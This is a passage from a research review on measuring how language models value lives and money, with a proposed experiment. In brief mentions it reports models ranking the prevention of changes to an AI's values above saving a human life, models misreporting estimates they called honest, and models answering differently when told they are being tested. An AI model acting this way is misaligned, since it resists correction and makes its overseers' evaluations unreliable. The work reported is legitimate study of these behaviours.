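Some of Marks and Vollberg's results suggest that a flat curve can come from how a model uses the scale. When each sum had its own prompt, Gemini 3 Flash gave small wins of up to £2 an average rating of about 38 out of 50, and large wins of £6 to £12 about 50, the top of the scale. Its ratings for losses were much closer to zero, at about −10 for small losses and −26 for large ones. Ratings were therefore about 1.3 times as strong for large wins as for small wins, but about 2.7 times as strong for large losses as for small losses. The limit at 50 probably explains part of this difference, although the model may also treat wins and losses differently.

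The models' choices also fit a coarse use of the scale better than a flat valuation, since GPT-5 nano's choices between gambles followed expected value rather than its flat ratings. But this is weak evidence, because the model may simply have calculated the expected values.

A ceiling on the rating scale can't explain every flat curve. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings barely rose with the size of the win, although they left almost half the positive scale unused. It may give higher ratings only to larger prizes, or it may rate any win as moderately good. Flat responses also occur without a rating scale. Models' votes on cleaner water depended little on the area improved, and the amounts people said they would pay to save birds depended little on the number of birds. Household budgets might explain some of this.

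Alternatively, Marks and Vollberg treat the ratings as showing how a model values outcomes, and propose that the model constructs this valuation in response to the prompt rather than retrieving one it already has. If so, the model may have no fixed V for the scale to distort, and would value £12 differently when that sum appears alone than when it appears in the list. If the flatness comes from coarse scale use, a better scale would recover the fixed value, but it can't recover a value that doesn't exist until the model processes the prompt. Stating the largest possible outcome in advance, as Hsee did with exam scores, would help show how much of the flatness comes from leaving the range unstated.

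The studies of text grading can't settle the question for lives. A grader has to work out the quality of an answer and may miss something, whereas the number of lives is printed in the prompt. Failure to notice the difference would therefore be a less plausible explanation for a tie between 100 and 10,000 lives than for a tie between two good essays. The graders also only had to say which answer was better. It is easy to rank saving 10,000 people above saving 100, but the open question is how much better a model considers it.

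## What do side-by-side choices about lives show?

Side-by-side choices show which of two rescues a model prefers, but they reveal little about how much more it values the larger one. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the strength of such preferences by fitting utilities to models' choices and using them to calculate exchange rates between lives. They reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The utilities rose with the logarithm of the number of lives, which looks like weak sensitivity to numbers, even though every prompt put two outcomes side by side.

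### From choices to exchange rates

Each prompt described two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to answer with one letter. In the experiments on nationality, each outcome was that a certain number of people from one country were saved from terminal illness.

According to the later conference version of *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues collected 20 answers for each pair of outcomes, ten in each order. Their main set of 500 outcomes has 124,750 possible pairs, and they asked about 8,965 of them. They chose the pairs in rounds, favouring pairs whose outcomes had close utilities in the previous round and had appeared in few comparisons.

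To turn the answers into utilities, they used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone. It assumes that the value placed on an outcome varies randomly around an average from one answer to the next:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

P(x ≻ y) is the probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y. μx and μy are the average utilities fitted to the two outcomes, and σx and σy are the standard deviations around those averages. The function Φ (phi) gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, so Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%. Two outcomes with the same average should each be chosen half the time. The wider the gap between the averages relative to the random variation, the more often the outcome with the higher average should be chosen.

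Software then searches for the values of μ and σ that best match the observed choices. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of choices between pairs left out of the fitting. The same procedure scored 50.3% on answers picked at random, so GPT-4o's choices followed a consistent order.

For the exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues drew a curve through the utilities for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

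Here U(N) is the utility of saving N people from that country, and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope a sets how fast utility rises with the number of people, and b is the utility of saving one person, since ln 1 is 0. Each country has its own a and b. The analysis excluded any good that the curve fitted poorly, with a mean squared error above 0.05.

The exchange rate between two countries comes from the numbers of lives at which their curves give equal utility. If both curves have a slope of 1 and Japan's b is 2.3 higher than that of the United States, saving one Japanese person has the same utility as saving ten Americans, because ln 10 is about 2.3. If the slopes differ, the rate depends on how many lives are being compared. Mazeika and colleagues combined comparisons in both directions to get a single rate for each pair of countries.

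By this method, GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. It also valued one atheist's life about as much as ten Christians' lives.

### Why the curve is logarithmic

When Marks and Vollberg showed two models a whole list of sums of money, the models' ratings rose almost in proportion to the sums. The curve from side-by-side choices about lives is logarithmic, perhaps because it was fitted to choices instead of ratings. Within one country, its shape depends on how often the model chose the smaller number of lives.

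Suppose a model chooses between saving M and N people from the same country, and σ is the same for both outcomes. Putting the logarithmic curve into the Thurstonian formula cancels b and leaves:

P(M ≻ N) = Φ(a ln(M/N) / (σ√2))

M and N affect the choice probability only through their ratio. If a = 1 and σ = 0.5, the model chooses saving 20 people over saving 10 with probability Φ(ln 2 / (σ√2)) = Φ(0.69 / 0.71) = Φ(0.98), or about 84%. The probability of choosing 2,000 people over 1,000 is also about 84%, even though the difference is 1,000 lives instead of 10.

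The table compares this curve with a straight line on which every life adds the same utility. Both have constant σ, and the straight line is set to match the curve's answer in the first row.

| Choice | Logarithmic curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 20 lives over 10 | 84% | 84% |
| 110 lives over 100 | 55% | 84% |
| 1,010 lives over 1,000 | 51% | 84% |
| 2,000 lives over 1,000 | 84% | almost 100% |

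A logarithmic curve fits well if the model often makes mistakes when two numbers are close in ratio and rarely does when they are far apart. People make similar errors when comparing weights or the brightness of lights, a pattern known as Weber's law. These errors show how reliably someone can tell two quantities apart, not how much they value each one.

A model that values every life equally could produce the same choices. Suppose its estimate of each total is off by a random percentage, so that it compares M times one random factor with N times another. Taking logarithms turns this into a comparison of ln M plus an error with ln N plus another error, which is the logarithmic curve with constant noise. In the example above, a typical error would make the total seem about 1.65 times too large or too small. Choices between two rescues in the same country, however many there were, could not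 distinguish this model from one that values each additional life less.

Mazeika and colleagues note that preferences fix a utility function only "up to monotonic transformations", so any stretching or squeezing that keeps the outcomes in the same order represents the preferences equally well. For example, raising e to the power of ln N gives N, which turns the logarithmic curve into a straight line without changing which rescue is better. The Thurstonian model yields a single shape only because it adds an assumption about the noise.

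### When a model always picks the larger number

Capable models may make very few such mistakes. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic who had rerun parts of the experiment reported that models got obvious pairs right when asked about them directly. If a model always chooses the larger number of lives, its choices within one country show only how it ranks the rescues. With little enough noise, a straight line then fits those choices as well as a logarithmic curve does.

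The fitting method then has no single best answer, because widening the gaps between utilities always improves the fit slightly. Where it stops can depend on technical details such as the starting values and the number of steps. If it ends up spacing neighbouring rescues evenly, the shape of the curve will depend on which numbers the experimenter asked about, even if the model values lives the same way. Utilities for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 lives will lie on a logarithmic curve, and utilities for 100, 200, 300 and 400 will lie on a straight line.

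The fit also draws on comparisons between different goods, but these don't determine the curves' shape either. If a model is indifferent between saving ten people in Nigeria and 15 in Japan, it values the two rescues equally, but bending both countries' curves in the same way would leave every choice unchanged. The same is true of comparisons with money. If a model values one life the same as $1 million and ten lives the same as $10 million, its values for lives and money rise together, but the choices don't show how steeply.

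Unlike ratings, these utilities also can't be used to calculate the exponent ρ, because their zero point is arbitrary. Adding the same constant to every utility leaves the predictions unchanged but changes the exponent. With a slope of 1, if saving one person has a utility of 5, saving ten has a utility of 7.3 and the exponent is 0.16. If saving one person has a utility of 1 instead, saving ten has a utility of 3.3 and the exponent is 0.52.

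Gambles could help show what the curve's shape means. Mazeika and colleagues offered models gambles such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They compared each gamble's fitted utility with the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results, and found that the two were closer in more capable models. If the two matched for gambles over lives, a model with a logarithmic curve would value an even chance of saving either one person or 10,000 only as much as saving 100 people for certain. Someone who counts every life equally would value that gamble as much as saving about 5,000. But they report the result for all their gambles together, not for numbers of lives, and a dislike of risk could also lower the value of such a gamble.

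A logarithmic fit therefore doesn't prove that a model values each additional life less. The fitted utilities can be less sensitive to quantity than the model's own choices. The critic who reran the experiment found cases where $600,000 had a higher fitted utility than $800,000. The paper's first author replied that such errors come from noisy data on a limited number of pairs, and that asking about every pair often put the sums in the right order. The critic suggested checking on a sample of pairs that the model prefers more of a good thing, then assuming this when fitting the utilities.

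### Always answering "A"

Some of the variation that the Thurstonian model treats as random comes from language models picking the same letter regardless of the order of the options. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000.

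They argue that the model was indifferent at $3,000 and, because it couldn't answer that the options were equal, chose the same letter in both orders. Averaging the two orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, which the Thurstonian model represents as two equal utilities. Averaging also made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices across a wide range of models, which supports this reading. The critic also found the argument convincing.

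But averaging would also help if a bias towards one letter were overriding a weak preference, so the improvement doesn't prove indifference. GPT-4o might slightly prefer the car to $3,000 but show a preference only when the difference is large enough to overcome the bias. A similar doubt arises with Yagubyan's text graders, which kept choosing the same one of two good answers.

This matters for the shape of the curve for lives. A model might choose the larger rescue whenever it saves at least twice as many people, and otherwise answer "A". Averaging its choices over both orders of the options would make 1,000 and 1,500 lives look equally good, as it would 10 and 15. The choices would again depend on the ratio of the numbers, so a logarithmic curve would fit them fairly well, even though the pattern would come partly from a preference for the letter "A".

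The order of the options can have a large effect even when a life is at stake. In the critic's tests, GPT-4o mini chose $30 over saving one person from terminal illness in 68% of cases when the rescue was option A. With the order reversed, it chose the rescue almost every time. When the first author tried the same prompt, the model chose the rescue more than 95% of the time. When the critic repeated the request, the model sometimes favoured the money by about 60% to 40% and sometimes the rescue by about 90% to 10%. In the full ranking, nearly all sums of money ended up below the rescues, so this instability did not change how the two compared overall.

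### What happens to the other group?

The same critic suspected that models were not treating the two options as alternatives. The question asks which state of the world is preferable, without stating that choosing one group means the other will die, so a model could take the options as two pieces of news and pick the more welcome one. News that someone has recovered from malaria in Nigeria, where the disease is common, is simply good, but the same news from the United States may also mean that malaria is spreading there. A model could therefore prefer the Nigerian news without valuing Americans less.

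To test this, the critic reworded each option to also state who would die if it were chosen. For example, the option to save 600 Christians now added that 500 Muslims would die, and the option to save the 500 Muslims added that the 600 Christians would die. With this wording, GPT-4o's exchange rates moved much closer to equality.

| GPT-4o's fitted exchange rate | Original wording | Deaths stated |
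|---|---|---|
| American lives equal to one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives equal to one Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Christian lives equal to one atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives equal to one Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The groups stayed in the same order, but the critic was unsure whether the remaining gap between Christians and atheists was more than noise. Even with the original wording, in the rerun one Japanese life counted as much as about six American lives, while Mazeika and colleagues reported roughly ten.

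The first author answered that the experiment was meant to compare states of the world against an assumed starting point. People die of terminal illnesses everywhere, so unlike the malaria example, these rescues shouldn't imply anything else about a country. A version specifying that the patients "would otherwise die" had given similar utilities. Stating the deaths in the other group changes the states being compared, so the author would not expect identical results. The author also agreed that models do not have a single utility function. The conference version lists the unstated starting point as a limitation, because each model may assume a different one.

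This reply explains why the numbers might differ, but not which one represents the value of a life. A reader who hears that GPT-4o would trade ten Americans for one Japanese person assumes that the Americans die. When the prompt makes this explicit, the rate falls below two Americans per Japanese person. The smaller figure isn't necessarily the true one, because the new wording names both groups in both options and puts deaths next to rescues, which may lead a model to recognise a test of fairness and answer accordingly.

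### Trades nobody asked for

Another critic objected to the claim that GPT-4o is "willing to trade off" lives at these rates. Many readers would take the phrase to mean that GPT-4o would recommend sacrificing almost ten Americans to save one Japanese person in a war, or count a Japanese life ten times as heavily when comparing charities. They might also infer that, if it ran a company, it would tolerate ten times as many workplace deaths among American staff as among Japanese staff. The researchers tested none of these decisions. They recorded how often the model chose each option, fitted utilities to those frequencies, drew curves through the utilities and calculated where two of the curves met.

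The first author replied that the logarithmic curves matched the utilities closely and that the analysis excluded poor fits. The author also defended studying preferences between imaginary outcomes, arguing that most of us would be worried if someone said they hated people from a certain country, even if they hadn't hurt anybody.

The defence is partly reasonable, because a pattern of favouring some nationalities deserves attention even if no one has acted on it. But a close fit shows only that a curve summarizes a set of utilities well. It doesn't show what a model would do in a different situation, which is what the objection was about. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that asking a model outright whether it prefers one country's people may produce a denial, so two kinds of question can already give conflicting answers.

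Experiments on whether fitted utilities predict other behaviour have had mixed results. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Those answers were still statements about imaginary situations. Zhou and Ackerman tested performance on a task by promising models a preferred outcome in return for good writing, and found that the writing did not improve.

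The models in the original experiment also had to answer immediately with a letter. During the online discussion, the first author said that letting models reason first brought the exchange rates "much closer to 1", and that the paper would soon include these results. The conference version does not report them. If they hold up, the large differences between nationalities occur when models answer immediately, and a model that reasons first might apply the principle that lives count equally. But the claim was about exchange rates between groups, so it doesn't show whether reasoning also changes how utility rises with the number of lives.

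### The same choice in a different task

Reasoning before each choice does not make a model's utilities constant. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) let models reason for up to 768 tokens (words or parts of words) and varied the task. One version contained only the question. In the others, the model had to choose between two options as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, made more than 1.2 million choices in two experiments.

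The first experiment compared 15 countries on six traits, such as culture and life expectancy. With Llama 3.3 70B, switching between tasks produced a statistically significant change in 22 of 60 tests. Rewording the question produced one in 3 of 30 tests, and changing the temperature setting produced one in 8 of 150. The task therefore had a much larger effect than small changes in wording or random sampling would.

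For the second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues adapted the method of Mazeika and colleagues. They asked about every pair in a set of 50 outcomes, in both orders. The outcomes included averting one death in each of seven world regions, gaining or owing money, saving animals, and preventing an AI from being shut down. They fitted a separate Thurstonian model for each task and set the utility of "no change" to zero, so that all five tasks had a common reference point.

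They then divided one outcome's utility by another's and checked how much this ratio changed between tasks. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the five models. This figure ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they compared lives with $1 million or $100 million, the median was 1.89.

Trhlik and colleagues call these ratios exchange rates, but they differ from the rates that Mazeika and colleagues calculated. An outcome with twice the utility of another is worth two of the other only if utility rises in proportion to quantity. On a logarithmic curve, a small change in utility can correspond to a large change in the number of lives, so a shift of 2.47 in the ratio doesn't mean that 2.47 times as many people would be needed. Some of the shift is also sampling error, since the largest of five noisy estimates will exceed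 the smallest even if nothing has changed.

The ranking of all 50 outcomes was very similar from task to task, with an average correlation of 0.96. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and outcomes about human life were among the least stable. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three tasks.

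Such changes are consistent with the stability that Mazeika and colleagues found when they translated their questions, added typing errors or put unrelated computer code before them. Their outcomes ranged from receiving a coffee mug to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and across such a wide range the overall correlation can stay high even when outcomes of similar value switch places. Their tests also didn't change the model's task, apart from adding the unrelated code.

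Joint evaluation therefore doesn't yield one fixed valuation curve either. Every choice in these experiments presented two outcomes together, and the fitted utilities still changed with the wording and the task. It is unknown how much the shape of the curve for lives would change, because Trhlik and colleagues asked only about one death or one year of life in each region, not about larger numbers.

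## How could the two modes be compared for lives?

A researcher could compare the two modes by having the same model rate the same rescues alone and side by side, changing only the number of lives. The design proposed below adapts the prompts Marks and Vollberg used for money. It should be cheap to run, since they spent about $70 on model access for both of their experiments.

### The scenario and the four conditions

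In every prompt, a disaster has struck and a programme will save N people who would otherwise die. N is 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000. The question could read: "How good is this outcome? Answer with a number from 0 to 100, where 0 means no better than saving nobody and 100 means extremely good. You may use decimals." The question allows decimals because a model that rates outcomes in proportion to the number of lives saved, and rates saving 10,000 lives at 100, has to rate saving one life at 0.01.

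| Condition | What the model sees | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | One rescue | One rating |
| Earlier ratings in view | One rescue, below its previous questions and answers | One rating |
| List | All nine rescues in random order | Nine ratings |
| Forced choice | Two options | One letter |

Testing twelve wordings of the scenario 20 times each would take 2,160 separate prompts, another 2,160 prompts with earlier ratings visible, and 240 lists. The wordings could vary the disaster, the order of the sentences and the phrasing of the question.

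Another version of the list could show all nine rescues but ask the model to rate only one. If the curve is as steep as when the model rates all nine, the steepness doesn't depend on the model writing out a column of numbers.

Most of the forced-choice prompts should offer a choice between saving M lives for certain and saving N lives with probability p, since choices between certain rescues can't be used to calculate an exponent. If a model multiplies value by probability and switches to the gamble when p reaches p*, its exponent is ln p* / ln(M/N). For example, a model that switches at 10% when choosing between saving 100 lives for certain and a chance of saving 10,000 has an exponent of 0.5. A dislike of risk would make the exponent look lower.

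The experimenter should run all four conditions on the same days, mixed together. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked GPT-4o the same question about a runaway trolley on two dates nine days apart, and the share of "yes" answers fell from 30% to 14%. If the lists ran a week after the separate prompts, a change like that could be mistaken for an effect of comparison.

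### The slope gap

For each condition, the experimenter fits a straight line to the logarithms of the ratings:

ln r = a + ρ ln N

The slope ρ is the exponent of the rating curve. The main result is the slope gap, the slope from the list minus the slope from separate prompts. The table gives an example for one wording, with invented ratings for five of the nine numbers.

| Lives | Separate prompts | Earlier ratings in view | List |
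|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 52 | 20 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 63 | 40 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 78 | 65 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| Slope | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.83 |

For five evenly spaced points, the least-squares slope is twice the rise from the first point to the last, plus the rise from the second to the fourth, all divided by ten times the spacing between neighboring points. For the separate prompts, that is (2 × ln(95/40) + ln(78/52)) / (10 × ln 10), or 0.09. The side-by-side slope is 0.83, so the gap is 0.83 − 0.09 = 0.74.

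This calculation needs a scale with a true zero and no negative numbers. Negative numbers have no logarithm, and moving the zero changes the slope, just as it changes an exponent calculated from fitted utilities. If occasional ratings are zero, the experimenter can average repeated ratings before taking logarithms.

Negative numbers can also change how a model uses a scale. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models score the same texts on 16 scales. Changing one feature of the scale, such as its length or whether it included negative numbers, moved scores by about a tenth of the scale on average. Toxicity scores moved most, especially between scales with and without negative numbers. Toxicity was the only quality tested that runs from none to a lot, as the value of a rescue does. Repeating part of the comparison for lives on a scale from 0 to 1,000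 would show whether the slope depends on the scale.

### Why the wordings matter more than the repetitions

Suppose five wordings give slope gaps of 0.74, 0.66, 0.81, 0.12 and 0.70 (again invented), with an average of 0.61. If repeated answers to each wording vary little, giving each gap a standard error of 0.02, a 95% interval based only on repetitions runs from 0.59 to 0.62. An interval based on the variation among wordings runs from 0.26 to 0.95. The wider interval is the right one for a claim about how the model rates rescues, because other researchers will word the question differently.

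Wording can greatly change a model's answers. GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time when Himmelreich asked "Should I pull the lever?" but 99% of the time when he asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. Repeating either question more times would not have revealed the answer to the other. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing sample size on independent units, such as distinct prompts, rather than on the number of responses.

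To calculate the interval, the experimenter can draw twelve wordings at random from the twelve, allowing repeats, and average their slope gaps. Repeating this 2,000 times shows how much the average depends on the choice of wordings. Marks and Vollberg used a similar method but resampled simulated participants, who had all received the same wording. They therefore limit their conclusions to how the models behaved under the prompts used in the study.

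Repeating each prompt is still useful. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that researchers who collect only one answer per prompt can mistake random variation for an effect of wording.

### Is the list setting the scale?

When a model rates a list of rescues, its ratings may rise steeply with the number of lives only because it spreads them over whatever range the list covers. To test this, an experimenter can give the model two lists of nine rescues, one ranging from 1 to 10 lives and the other from 1 to 10,000, with both including a rescue of 10 people. If that rescue gets the top rating on the first list and almost nothing on the second, the model is rating it relative to the rest of the list.

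A model that values every life equally could also produce this result, since it has to lower its rating for 10 lives to leave room for 10,000. The ratio between the ratings of two rescues that appear on both lists is more informative. If ratings are proportional to lives saved, 10 lives get 3.3 times as many points as 3 lives on either list. If the model instead rates only by rank, and the short list contains 1 to 8 and 10 lives, then 3 and 10 lives get 25 and 100 points on the short list but 12.5 and 25 on the long one. The ratio falls from 4 to 2, which would show that the list affects the relative ratings of the rescues as well as the scale.

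Two further conditions use separate prompts. One states fixed endpoints for the rating scale, such as "100 means saving 10,000 people", a check that Marks and Vollberg say they did not run. The evaluation is then no longer purely separate, but it tests whether knowing the range is enough to make ratings rise more steeply with the number of lives.

The other condition removes the upper limit by asking for the most public money worth spending on the rescue. Money has a true zero and the same unit in every prompt. The psychologist S. S. Stevens instead let people choose their own numbers for how strong something seemed, and *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up of GPT-5.5's Implicit Reading of Visual Encoding* (2026) fits his power function to GPT-5.5's judgments of visual quantities. Freely chosen numbers would work for the list, but a model could choose a new unit in each separate prompt.

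### Answers that follow the letter

The forced-choice prompts need to show the options in both orders, but averaging the two orders can hide a bias. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas, such as consistency versus mercy. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times, with the labels A and B swapped half the time. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 20 times in each order, so averaging the two orders makes it look evenly split between the two values.

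Won and colleagues call this position lock and count a dilemma as locked if the letter the model picks most often is the same in both orders. In the original setup, DeepSeek V4 Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas, Opus 4.8 on 11, Claude Sonnet 5 on 9 and GPT-5.5 on none. A model with no preferences would appear locked on about six dilemmas by chance, so Sonnet 5's result is inconclusive.

With reasoning enabled, DeepSeek and Opus 4.8 each picked the same letter every time on only four dilemmas, and DeepSeek's choices became much more decided. This weakens Mazeika and colleagues' argument that a model which always picks the same letter is indifferent. However, reasoning may have created preferences that the model did not have when it answered immediately, and Won and colleagues do not treat the answers it gave after reasoning as its true values.

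The experimenter should report the share of locked pairs beside every result and compare it with the share expected by chance. If a model is locked at every probability in a gamble, it has no switching point, so its choices can't be used to estimate an exponent.

### Reasoning, refusals and signs of a test

Each condition should run with visible reasoning on and off, because reasoning can change the size of answers. When Alexander and Kling asked for the highest acceptable tax for cleaner water, letting models reason first multiplied the answers of Claude Haiku 4.5 by 2.8 and those of GPT-4o by 2.3. This would change the slope only if reasoning multiplied answers about small and large rescues by different factors.

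The experimenter also has to check whether the model reasoned before answering. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 did so on only 127 of Won and colleagues' 720 prompts. The reasoning text may show a rule such as "one point per hundred lives", but it doesn't prove how the model reached its rating. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found in *Value Leakage* that Claude models often described their estimates of a quantity as honest while adjusting them until they triggered a donation to a good cause.

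Some models will refuse to rate a rescue or reply that all lives are equal. "All lives are equal" could mean that each life adds the same value, which supports an exponent of 1, or that saving one person is as good as saving a thousand, which supports an exponent of 0. The experimenter should therefore record the model's explanation along with any number it gives. The experimenter should also report refusals separately for each number of lives, because leaving them out could change the slope if a model mostly refuses to rate small rescues.

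Automatic scoring can also turn refusals into choices. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to choose in 26 of 40 answers, but Won and colleagues' original software treated a letter in the text of the refusals as the model's choice. The researchers later counted only answers that began with A or B.

A second version of the forced choice should allow "equally good" as an answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing abstract values. The models gave these answers 48% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. The share may be much lower when both options save lives and only the number differs.

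Models changed their answers in Chupilkin's war scenarios when they were told they were being tested, so some prompts should include such a cue. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) provides prompts with increasingly explicit cues, from a plain prompt, through notes about logging and safety review, to a statement that the conversation is a scored safety evaluation. If the slope gap is similar with and without the cue, the cue can't explain the gap, although a model may suspect a test even when the prompt doesn't mention one.

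Models' training data probably also includes writing about the psychology of large numbers, so the scenario should be new and avoid the birds in oil ponds and refugee camps of the published studies. The experimenter can also ask the model, in a separate prompt, which psychological effect the question seems designed to test. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) used a similar check and found that recognising a study was neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to reproduce the study's human results. The model's answer therefore can't establish whether it is imitating the published effect.

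### What the results would mean

Experimenters should decide how they will interpret the results before collecting them. Alexander and Kling recorded their predictions before the second round of their water survey. With this many conditions, some differences will appear by chance, so the slope gap should be the main test. Even a small gap matters over this range, because raising the exponent by 0.1 makes the ratio of the rating for 10,000 lives to the rating for one life 2.5 times as large.

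| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Separate and list slopes are both near 1 | The model rates lives roughly in proportion in both modes, so the flattening found for money doesn't carry over. |
| The separate slope is low and the list slope is near 1, but stating the endpoints brings the separate slope close to 1 | The model didn't know what range the scale had to cover. |
| The separate slope is low, but spending answers in separate prompts rise in proportion to lives | The 0–100 scale hid differences that the model can express in money. |
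| The list slope is near 1, but separate ratings stay flat even with endpoints, and so do spending answers | Seeing the other rescues changes the judgment, not just the use of the scale. |
| The list slope is steep, but the ratio between the same two rescues changes from list to list | The list slope partly reflects the experimenter's choice of numbers. |
| All slopes are low, including those from spending answers and gambles | The model probably values each additional life less. |
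| Slopes vary more between wordings than between conditions | No single exponent describes how the model values lives. |

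## What follows for utilities built from one-at-a-time ratings?

If models' ratings flatten for lives as they do for money, separate ratings can still put rescues in the right order but will misstate how far apart they are. That matters because people multiply utilities by probabilities, add them across events, and compare them between groups to get exchange rates.

The table shows the results of these calculations for two exponents that Marks and Vollberg estimated for GPT-5 nano's ratings of small wins, 0.16 in separate prompts and 0.98 in a list. Both exponents come from ratings of money rather than lives and serve here only as an illustration.

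| Question | Formula | ρ = 0.16 | ρ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people must an even chance save to match saving 10 for certain? | 10 × 2^(1/ρ) | 761 | 20 |
| How much do two rescues of 500 people count, compared with one rescue of 1,000? | 2^(1−ρ) | 1.8 times | 1.01 times |
| If rescues in group A get ratings 10% higher than equal rescues in group B, how many B lives match one A life? | 1.1^(1/ρ) | 1.8 | 1.1 |

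### Gambles

If V(N) = kN^ρ, saving 10 people for certain has a utility of k × 10^ρ. An even chance of saving N people, with nobody saved otherwise, has a utility of ½ × k × N^ρ. These utilities are equal when N^ρ = 2 × 10^ρ, which gives N = 10 × 2^(1/ρ). When ρ is 0.16, 2^(1/ρ) is about 76.1, so N is about 761. A program that used these utilities would save 10 people for certain rather than take an even chance of saving 760, although the gamble would save 380 people on average.

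The caution in this choice comes entirely from the shape of the rating curve, because the questions behind the ratings included no gamble between rescues. Some people would accept a lower average number of lives saved to avoid the risk of saving nobody, but these ratings don't measure that preference.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) cites the standard result on which changes to utilities leave risky choices the same. Adding a constant to every utility or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't affect those choices, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which day is warmer on average. Changing the shape of the utility curve can affect them, even if every outcome stays in the same order.

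Models' choices about gambles for money did not follow their flat ratings. In separate prompts, the ratings predicted 64% of Gemini 3 Flash's choices and 82% of GPT-5 nano's. Marks and Vollberg also fitted the curves of money-based formulas to the choices themselves, and the best of these formulas predicted 92% and 95%.

### Sums

Two rescues of 500 people each have a total utility of 2 × k × 500^ρ, while one rescue of 1,000 people has a utility of k × 1,000^ρ. The ratio is 2^(1−ρ), so with an exponent of 0.16, the same 1,000 people count for about 1.8 times as much when they are split into two events.

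The distortion grows as the same number of lives is split into smaller events. Ten rescues of 100 people count 6.9 times as much as one rescue of 1,000, and a thousand rescues of one person count 331 times as much. A flood defence that saves 1,000 people over ten years would score differently depending on whether its benefits were recorded by flood, by year or as a single total. With an exponent of 0.98, a thousand rescues of one person count only 1.15 times as much as one rescue of 1,000.

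### Exchange rates

Suppose a model's rating for saving N lives is k × N^ρ, where ρ is the same for two groups of people but k is 10% higher for group A than for group B. Saving one life in A then gets the same rating as saving M lives in B when k_A = k_B × M^ρ, so M = 1.1^(1/ρ). M is about 1.8 when ρ is 0.16 and about 1.1 when ρ is 0.98.

Comparing the ratings directly would give a 10% preference for group A, while solving for the numbers of lives that get equal ratings would give an 80% preference. The second figure is easier to defend because, if the model converts value into ratings the same way for both groups, equal ratings mean equal value, however much the scale compresses differences.

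But a flat curve also magnifies errors. With an exponent of 0.16, a 1% error in the ratio of two ratings becomes an error of about 6% in the exchange rate. Ratings of 62 and 60 give a rate of 1.23. If a model only uses multiples of five and gives one group 65 and the other 60, the rate is 1.65. With an exponent of 0.03, which Marks and Vollberg found for Claude Sonnet 4.5's wins, a 10% gap in ratings becomes a rate of 24. A slight difference in wording or rounding could look like a large preference for one nationality. Magnified rating errors can't explain the exchange rates Mazeika and colleagues reported, because they used forced choices instead of ratings.

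### What survives

Ratings made alone can still rank rescues if they rise with the number of lives, and a program that only has to pick the best of several outcomes that are certain needs only this ranking. Rounding can erase the ranking when the numbers of lives are close. With an exponent of 0.16, for example, if saving 100 lives is rated 60, saving 110 would be rated only 60.9.

Comparisons also remain valid when the same number of people is at stake in each group. With 100 people in each, for example, N^ρ cancels, so the exponent doesn't affect which group is rated higher. The model must still judge both groups by the same standard, which people did not do when they judged cancer and cyanide fishing separately.

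Evidence from other goods suggests that the order of ratings carries over from separate to side-by-side judgments better than their size does. Betley and colleagues had models rate leisure activities one at a time from 0 to 100, then asked them in a separate context to choose randomly between two activities for a user. GPT models, Gemini and some Claude models still favoured the activities they had rated higher.

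Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested the size of models' preferences as well as their order. They gave six models a description of a customer and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In some prompts, they asked for the most the customer would pay for a single item. In others, they showed two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the customer indifferent between them.

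Answers to the first kind of question predict answers to the second. Suppose a model's answers put the most the customer would pay at $200 for room A and $260 for room B. If A costs $150 and B costs $180, the customer gains $50 from A and $80 from B, so B's price could rise by $30 before the customer stopped preferring it.

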